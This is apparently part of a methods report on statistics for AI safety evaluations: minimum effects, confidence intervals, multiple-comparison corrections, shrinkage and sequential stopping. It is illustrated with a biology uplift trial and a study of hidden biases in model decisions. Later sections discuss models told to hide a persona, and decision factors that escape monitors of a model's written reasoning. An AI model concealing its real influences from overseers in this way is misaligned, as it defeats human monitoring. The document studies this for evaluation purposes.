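The last column shows the chance that the upper limit of the interval falls below 10 points when both groups succeed 20% of the time. A trial with 291 people per group can't produce another threshold-only result, because an estimate of 10 points would be significant. Its result can still be undecided, since an estimate of 5 points would have an interval from about −2 to +12. The trial would need about 570 people per group for the interval to be too narrow to include both zero and 10.

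The evaluators should analyse the new participants separately, or combine the two trials using a method that accounts for their having seen the first trial's results. Adding participants until the result is significant raises the false-alarm rate.

A trial of nearly 600 people may take months. Meanwhile, the developer can take a provisional precaution and say in advance what result would end it. For example, it could keep the extra filter until a follow-up of the stated size is complete, then remove it if the upper limit of the confidence interval is below 10 points.

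### The trial of 153 novices

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues involved all of these choices. The model group could use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the safety classifiers that normally screen requests. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

Their plan for about 75 people per group assumed a one-sided test at the 5% level and that completion of the core sequence (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) would rise from 18.8% to 40.4%. Experts and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12% and 27%.

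The plan assumed that 58.5% of the internet group would succeed at DNA assembly and 42% at virus production, but only about 18% and 12% did. With so few successes, power fell to about 36% to detect a doubling of the odds and 73% to detect a tripling. The study would have needed roughly 315 people per group, about four times as many as took part, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

| Outcome | Internet only | With models | Difference and 95% interval, in points | One-sided p-value |
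|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence (primary outcome) | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to +6.9) | 0.759 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | +13.6 (−1.8 to +28.1) | 0.059 |
| DNA assembly | 18.4% | 15.6% | −2.8 (−14.9 to +9.2) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | +6.3 (−5.2 to +17.8) | 0.192 |
| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 10.4% | +3.8 (−5.6 to +13.4) | 0.290 |
| Cell culture, participants who completed the protocol | 62.5% | 79.7% | +17.2 (+1.5 to +31.8) | 0.025 |

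Hong and colleagues did not set a minimum effect. If δ were 10 points, purely as an illustration, the rules would give these verdicts:

| Rule | Core sequence | Cell culture, everyone | Cell culture, completed the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule | Not real | Real | Real |
| Interval rule | Not real | Not real | Real |
| Both-conditions rule | Not real | Not real | Real |
| Minimum-effect test | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
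| Clearing rule | Cleared | Not cleared | Not cleared |

The verdict that clears the models on the core sequence depends on measuring the effect in percentage points. As a ratio, the model group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with the models cutting success by three quarters or more than doubling it. If the minimum effect were a doubling of the success rate, the result would be undecided. Hong and colleagues conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures, but nine successes in 153 people are too few to support that conclusion.

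The estimate for cell culture is above the minimum, but its interval includes zero. The bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points gives a best estimate of about 8.5 points, a 92% chance of some improvement and a 40% chance of at least 10 points, almost the same as in the invented trial. Whether the result is significant at the 5% level depends on which of two defensible tests is used. The researchers first registered a one-sided z-test, which relies on the bell-curve approximation, and switched to Fisher's exact test before they knew who was in which group. They switched because they had too few successes for the approximation. That was true of the core sequence, but 95 people succeeded at cell culture, where the z-test gives a p-value of about 0.04 and Fisher's exact test gives one above 0.05.

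Among participants who completed the protocol, mostly by attending at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the cell-culture result was significant. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model group had 11 more successes than the internet group both among all participants (53 against 42) and among those who completed the protocol (51 against 40). Leaving out the other 25 people, nearly all of whom had failed the task, only meant dividing the same difference by smaller groups. Attendance can also depend on how well the work is going, so the comparison no longer has the full protection of random assignment.

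The researchers pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. It estimated that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% chance that they help. This analysis uses more information than an analysis of any single task, but the researchers chose it after seeing the low completion rates, so it is better suited to planning the next trial than to drawing conclusions from this one. A ratio of 1.42 would also mean very different gains on different tasks, adding about 23 percentage points to the internet group's success rate in cell culture but fewer than 3 to its rate on the core sequence.

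Measures of partial progress also favored the model group. Its members succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, with an interval from one to 11 days. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the model group reached the step. The same people took these steps in sequence, so the 22 comparisons are not independent. But counting steps gives some information about every participant, including those who never finished, so a follow-up could use progress as its main measure.

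Zhang and colleagues found a much clearer effect in a computer-based study of novices. Access to language models raised accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about 3.5. The 4.16 they report is an odds ratio. The lower limit of its interval is 2.63, so the choice of test is unlikely to change the conclusion. The two trials tested different skills, so their results do not contradict each other.

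### What a report should say

As Lohse explains, evaluators can compare the same confidence interval with both zero and a minimum. A report should give the estimate, the interval, δ and the date evaluators set it, and its wording should match where the interval lies. The examples below use a δ of 10 points. Those with decimals come from the trial by Hong and colleagues, and the others are invented.

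| Estimate | 95% interval | Example, in points | Verdict | What the report should say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least δ | Entirely above δ | +25 (+16 to +34) | Real and large enough to matter | "The model raises success by more than our minimum." |
| At least δ | Above zero but includes δ | +17.2 (+1.5 to +31.8) | Real, size undecided | "The model raises success, but the rise may be smaller than our minimum." |
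| At least δ | Includes zero | +16 (−1 to +33) | Undecided | "The estimate exceeds our minimum, but we can't rule out no effect or a rise of 33 points. We plan a follow-up with 291 people per group and will keep the extra filter until it reports." |
| Below δ | Above zero but includes δ | +8 (+1 to +15) | Real, size undecided | "The model raises success, and the rise may reach our minimum." |
| Below δ | Includes both zero and δ | +6.3 (−5.2 to +17.8) | Undecided | "The trial was too small to show an effect or to rule out one that matters." |
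| Below δ | Between zero and δ | +2 (+1 to +3) | Real but too small to matter | "The model raises success by less than our minimum." |
| Below δ | Includes zero and ends below δ | −1.4 (−9.9 to +6.9) | Cleared at this minimum | "A rise of 10 points or more is unlikely. Because few people succeeded in either group, we also report the ratio, which could be as high as 2.6." |

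## Testing many effects and looking at the data more than once

The error rates in earlier sections apply to one effect, tested once. Safety evaluations often cover many behaviours, and evaluators often check the results before they have collected all the data. Either practice makes it more likely that some effect will appear real by chance.

Suppose evaluators test whether a cue in the prompt worsens any of 20 independent behaviours. For each behaviour, they send 50 requests with the cue and 50 different ones without it. The base rate is 50%, δ is 10 points, and the cue has no effect. If a is the false-alarm rate of one test, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − a)²⁰.

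| Rule | False-alarm rate for one behaviour | At least one false alarm in 20 | Average number of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule | 16% | 97% | 3.2 |
| Interval rule | 2.5% | 40% | 0.5 |

These figures count only false alarms in the harmful direction. If the behaviours are related, false alarms tend to occur together, so the values in the third column would be lower but those in the last column would stay the same.

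The count of tests has to include those that evaluators could have reported but did not. In *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) reexamine the finding that the most attractive parents have more daughters. They count 20 plausible ways to compare the groups, because the survey recorded attractiveness on a five-point scale in three waves. The published comparison had a p-value of 0.015, which is unremarkable for the smallest of 20 p-values.

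### Correcting a list of p-values

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a p-value must be below 0.05/20, or 0.0025, to count as significant. This keeps the chance of one or more false alarms, in either direction, at or below 5%, but it also means missing more real effects. With 50 requests per condition, the observed difference needed for significance rises from about 20 points to 30, and the chance of detecting a true 20-point effect falls from 52% to 15%.

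The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of effects called real that are not, rather than the chance of any false alarm. Evaluators sort the m p-values from smallest to largest and compare the i-th with a limit of i × 0.05/m. They find the last p-value at or below its limit, then call that effect and all those earlier in the list real.

A list of seven p-values shows the difference. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) told GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer political questions as a Democrat or a Republican and to hide that identity. They then measured how often it agreed with each proposition.

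| Comparison | Change in agreement | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Passes Bonferroni (0.0071)? | Passes Benjamini–Hochberg? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical Republican against no identity | +38.7 points | 0.00005 | 0.0071 | Yes | Yes |
| Republican against no identity | +23.4 | 0.001 | 0.0143 | Yes | Yes |
| Democrat against no identity | +14.5 | 0.004 | 0.0214 | Yes | Yes |
| Radical Democrat against no identity | +12.9 | 0.008 | 0.0286 | No | Yes |
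| Republican against Democrat | +12.2 | 0.065 | 0.0357 | No | No |
| Radical Republican against Republican | +9.1 | 0.302 | 0.0429 | No | No |
| Radical Democrat against Democrat | +4.8 | 0.453 | 0.0500 | No | No |

Arcuschin and colleagues used Bonferroni and reported three effects. Benjamini–Hochberg would add the fourth. If none of the seven effects were real, a cut-off of 0.008 would produce an average of 7 × 0.008 = 0.056 false alarms, which is small compared with the four effects called real. The tests are not independent, because several of the comparisons share the same baseline answers. Bonferroni is still valid for dependent tests but stricter than necessary, and Arawjo warns against it when comparisons share items. The basic Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee assumes independence, although later versions allow some kinds of dependence.

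Bonferroni is appropriate when a positive result would stop a release, because even one false alarm would be a serious problem. If the results are only used to list behaviours for further testing, a few wrong entries just waste some effort, so Benjamini–Hochberg is a better fit.

The threshold rule can't be corrected for multiple comparisons in the same way because it has no significance level to divide. A 10-point minimum would pass the first five comparisons in the table, including one with a p-value of 0.065, regardless of how many comparisons were made. Evaluators can reduce false alarms only by raising δ or collecting more data. In the example with 20 behaviours, reducing the chance of any false alarm to 5% would require either about 390 requests per condition or a δ of 28 points, which would no longer be based on harm.

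Evaluators need no correction for multiple testing if they release a model only when it has been cleared on all 20 behaviours, because a model with one dangerous behaviour still has to pass the test for that behaviour, which happens at most 2.5% of the time. But with 400 requests per condition, a harmless model has an 81% chance of being cleared on each behaviour and only about a 1% chance of being cleared on all 20.

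Evaluators who want to claim separately that each of several capabilities is absent need to correct for multiple testing, and Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive Bonferroni and Simes corrections. With 20 capabilities and the Bonferroni correction, evaluators need 597 trials without a success to claim that a given capability occurs less than 1% of the time, compared with 299 without the correction.

### Pulling extreme estimates towards the average

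Corrections of this kind widen the intervals without changing the estimates, whereas a hierarchical model changes the estimates themselves. It treats the true effects on the 20 behaviours as draws from one distribution, usually a bell curve, and estimates its centre and spread from the data. It then applies the shrinkage formula from earlier, but moves each estimate towards the average of all 20 instead of towards zero.

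Suppose the 20 estimates average 2 points and have a variance of 125. Chance contributes 100, the square of the 10-point standard error, which leaves 25 for real differences. The standard deviation of the true effects, τ, is therefore 5 points, and the multiplier τ²/(τ² + SE²) is 0.2. One behaviour's estimate of 24 points shrinks to 2 + 0.2 × 22, or 6.4 points. Before shrinkage, its interval ran from about +4 to +44 and passed both rules. After shrinkage, the interval runs from about −2 to +15, and the effect has a 21% chance of being at least 10 points. These figures ignore the uncertainty in the average and in τ, which a full analysis would include.

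Gelman and colleagues tested hierarchical models on simulated coaching programmes in eight schools, where the true effects differed little and the estimates were noisy. When they compared every pair of schools in the ordinary way, 47% of 1,000 simulations produced at least one significant difference, and only 63% of the significant differences had the right sign. With a hierarchical model, 5% of simulations produced a significant difference, and 89% of the significant differences had the right sign. They think the usual corrections for multiple comparisons address the wrong problem, because few effects are exactly zero and getting an effect's direction or size wrong is a more serious mistake.

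Shrinkage improves accuracy on average across behaviours. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) proves that the shrunken estimates have a lower mean squared error than the raw ones if the effects follow the assumed distribution. In the example, the typical error falls from 10 points to about 4.5. But the bell curve fits badly when an evaluator is looking for one dangerous behaviour among many harmless ones. If 19 true effects are zero and one is 40 points, the model will estimate a τ of about 9 points and shrink an accurate estimate of 40 to about 18. A distribution with heavier tails shrinks such outliers less. Evaluators can also group behaviours that they expect to be similar, and retest any behaviour with an extreme raw estimate.

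### Why repeated looks raise the false-alarm rate

Testing one effect repeatedly as data come in also makes false alarms more likely. Suppose evaluators collect data in five equal batches, test all the data so far at the 5% level after each batch, and stop at the first significant result. When no effect exists, they will still find one in about 14% of studies, and in about 7% it will be in the harmful direction. The 14% rate is lower than the 23% for five independent tests because each look reuses the earlier data. The rate rises to about 25% with 20 looks, and with no limit on the number of looks, a significant result is certain to appear eventually.

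Adding data only after a threshold-only result is a scheme of this kind. Suppose a trial has 50 people per group, a base rate of 50% and a δ of 10 points. The evaluators report a significant rise at once and stop if the estimate is below 10 points. If the estimate is at least 10 points but not significant, they recruit another 50 people per group and test everyone together at the usual level. The false-alarm rate rises from 2.5% to about 3.7%, although each test looks valid by itself. The increase comes from giving only the promising results a second chance and then using a cut-off meant for a single test, not from the extra people.

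### A fixed second stage

The simplest remedy is to fix the size of the second stage in advance and decide on its data alone. The first stage then serves only to choose what to test again, so a lenient rule does little damage there. For the 20 behaviours, a plan could run as follows:

1. Test each behaviour with 50 requests per condition, or 2,000 requests in all.
2. Carry forward every behaviour with an estimate of at least 10 points. If the cue has no effect on anything, about three will pass.
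3. Test each of those with 400 new requests per condition. For three behaviours, this takes 2,400 requests.
4. Apply Bonferroni to the number carried forward. With three, the cut-off is 2.39 standard errors, or about 8.5 points.

The chance of any false alarm in the harmful direction is at most 2.5%. Evaluators could instead use the same 4,400 requests in a single stage, with 110 per condition for each behaviour and a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests. Their cut-off would then be about 20 points.

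| True effect on one behaviour | Chance of a call in two stages | Chance of a call in one stage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 33% | 6% |
| 20 points | 84% | 48% |

The two-stage plan does better because it uses most of its later requests on behaviours that might matter. Its weakness is that the first screen misses half of all true 10-point effects. Carrying forward every behaviour with a positive estimate would keep 84% of these effects, but it would also carry forward about ten harmless behaviours and raise the total to about 10,000 requests.

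### O'Brien–Fleming limits

Discarding first-stage data is affordable when the data are automated requests, but not when they come from people in a laboratory. Group sequential designs keep all the data and use stricter cut-offs at the early looks. Under the O'Brien–Fleming method, the cut-off at look k of K is C × √(K/k) standard errors, where statisticians choose C to hold the overall error rate at 5%. For five looks, C is 2.04. In a trial that recruits 80 people per group at a time, with success rates near 50%, the cut-offs are:

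| Look | People per group | Ordinary 5% cut-off | O'Brien–Fleming cut-off, in standard errors | O'Brien–Fleming cut-off, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 15.5 points | 4.56 | 36.1 |
| 2 | 160 | 11.0 | 3.23 | 18.0 |
| 3 | 240 | 8.9 | 2.63 | 12.0 |
| 4 | 320 | 7.7 | 2.28 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 400 | 6.9 | 2.04 | 7.2 |

Only a very large effect can stop the trial at the first look, and the final cut-off is barely higher than in a trial with a single look. The power to detect a true 10-point effect falls only from 81% to about 80%, and the trial can end early if the model is very dangerous. An estimate from a trial that stopped early is likely to be too high, because it had to pass a high cut-off.

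### Testing after every result

The sequential probability ratio test, which Wald also developed, allows a decision after every observation. Evaluators name two hypotheses and keep a running ratio of how probable the data are under each. For example, a test might send a model the same requests with and without a cue and count only the requests where the two answers differ. If the cue has no effect, the answer with the cue should be more harmful in half of those cases. The alternative hypothesis might be that it is more harmful in three quarters of them.

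Each difference towards harm multiplies the ratio by 0.75/0.5, which is 1.5, and each difference the other way multiplies it by 0.25/0.5, which is 0.5. For a 2.5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, Wald's approximate limits are 0.8/0.025 = 32 and 0.2/0.975 = 0.21. The evaluators call the effect real when the ratio reaches 32, decide against it when the ratio falls to 0.21, and otherwise keep testing. Nine differences towards harm in a row are enough to call the effect real, since 1.5⁹ is about 38. If there is also one difference the other way, it takes 11 differences towards harm.

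On average, the test needs about 10 differing requests if the cue has no effect and 19 if the alternative is true, compared with about 30 in a test of fixed size. This reduction depends on the chosen alternative. If the true share is 60%, which lies between the two hypotheses, the test can run longer and has less power than planned.

A confidence sequence doesn't require evaluators to name an alternative or schedule their looks at the data. It is a series of intervals, one after each observation, with at most a 5% chance that any of them ever misses the true effect. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an ordinary interval's coverage holds only at a sample size chosen beforehand, and may fail when the data determine the stopping point. With a confidence sequence, evaluators can stop whenever they like and still apply the interval rule, the minimum-effect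 test or the clearing rule to the latest interval.

Intervals that stay valid however often evaluators check the data are wider than ordinary ones. In one common construction, based on a normal mixture, the interval extends about 3.0 standard errors each way at the sample size evaluators tune it for, and further at other sizes. With 400 people per group, the estimated effect would have to be about 10.7 points for the interval to exclude zero, compared with 7.2 under O'Brien–Fleming. Matching the width of an ordinary interval takes about 2.4 times as much data. That trade-off is reasonable for automated tests that evaluators monitor continuously, but poor for a trial with two or three planned looks.

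Some evaluators stop when an estimate is precise enough, whatever its value. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, software from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing an item or a task once its interval is narrow enough or has stopped shrinking. In nine test settings, it would have removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials, and the scores differed from the full results by an average of 0.6 points on a 100-point scale. This approach avoids the obvious bias of stopping once a result is significant, but for rare behaviours the width still depends on the results, because a run without a success produces a narrow interval near zero. Optstop therefore multiplies the width by five when estimated performance is below 1%. The close match in scores doesn't show that the intervals keep their stated coverage, and *CELEUS* (2026) warns that many efficient evaluation methods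 lose that coverage when evaluators monitor the interval and use it to decide when to stop.

### Seventy-nine possible biases in one model

In their main study, Arcuschin and colleagues tested many effects and looked at the data more than once. They searched for factors that sway a model's decisions but rarely appear in its written reasoning, because people who monitor that reasoning would miss them. They tested seven models on decisions about job, loan and university applications. One language model proposed factors, such as gender or fluency in Spanish. For each factor, another model wrote two versions of each application that differed in that factor. The tested model then accepted or rejected each version.

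For each factor, the researchers applied McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs where the two decisions differ and checks whether significantly more of them go one way. They dropped a factor if the model cited it in more than 30% of the responses where the decision changed. For QwQ-32B on the hiring task, 79 factors reached the testing stage, so the Bonferroni correction lowered the significance level to 0.05/79, or about 0.0006, which corresponds to 3.42 standard errors.

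Testing began with about 200 applications and roughly doubled at each stage. At each stage, the researchers divided the significance cut-off by the square root of the share of applications used so far, a form of the O'Brien–Fleming rule. With 200 of the 1,336 job applications, a factor's estimated effect had to be 8.8 standard errors from zero to count as significant, and with half of them 4.8. They also stopped testing a factor if simulations gave it less than a 1% chance of ever becoming significant. This second rule can miss real effects, but it doesn't add false positives. Together, the two stopping rules cut the cost of the study by about a third, from roughly $7,500 to $5,000.

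The false-alarm rate for each factor can exceed the target, though by no more than a factor of two, because the last stage uses a cut-off of 3.42. That is the value for a single look, but the earlier looks have already used some of the permitted error. A full O'Brien–Fleming design would set the cut-off a little higher. The researchers also corrected separately for each of the 21 combinations of model and task. At 5% each, that allows about one false detection in the whole study, or two with the looser cut-off, few compared with the 52 biases they found.

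The final samples ranged from 766 to 2,500 pairs. With 1,600 pairs, and differing decisions in 20% of them, the minimum detectable effect is 3.1 points at the 5% significance level and 4.6 points at the 0.1% level. The corrections require a level closer to 0.1%. The median detected effect was only 3.1 points. At the 0.1% level, a test with 1,600 pairs would detect an effect of that size about 30% of the time if decisions differed in 20% of pairs, but nearly always if they differed in 5%. The observed share ranged from 5% to 20%, so power varied greatly between factors. When the researchers repeated the loan task five times with Gemma 3 12B, they found a gender bias every time but an ethnicity bias only twice.

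The effect sizes that Arcuschin and colleagues report are more likely to be too high than too low, because strict cut-offs and early stopping both favour overestimates. They describe the sizes as lower bounds because their strict tests suppress borderline detections, but that reasoning applies to the number of biases, not to their sizes. They also set no minimum effect. With a minimum δ of 5 points, 7 of the 27 biases they list with intervals would pass the threshold rule.

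The 95% intervals exclude zero in only 35 of the 52 cases, and Arcuschin and colleagues do not explain how the other 17 qualified. A factor that passes a test far stricter than the 5% level should have a 95% interval that excludes zero if the test and the interval treat the data in the same way. But McNemar's test uses the pairing between the two versions of each application, while the researchers computed the intervals with the Agresti–Caffo method, which assumes two separate groups. Most applications received the same decision in both versions, so ignoring the pairing made the intervals much too wide.

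QwQ-32B's bias towards candidates who speak Spanish shows how large the mismatch between the p-value and the interval is. The estimate is 4.0 points from 1,175 pairs, with a p-value of 0.0000006, but the published interval of +0.3 to +7.7 points would normally accompany a p-value of about 0.03. The reported p-value implies that decisions differed in about 89 pairs, with roughly 68 in favour of the Spanish speaker and 21 against. A paired 95% interval from those counts would run from about +2.4 to +5.6 points.

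All the detected biases count as real under the test the researchers used, but 17 of them, a third, would not under a rule based on the published intervals. Those 17 are therefore not threshold-only results, and their intervals are no reason to doubt them. Evaluators can avoid such contradictions by building the interval from the same test, with the same pairing and corrected cut-off. For the Spanish example, which stopped early, that cut-off was about 3.6 standard errors, and the matching interval runs from about +1.1 to +6.9 points.
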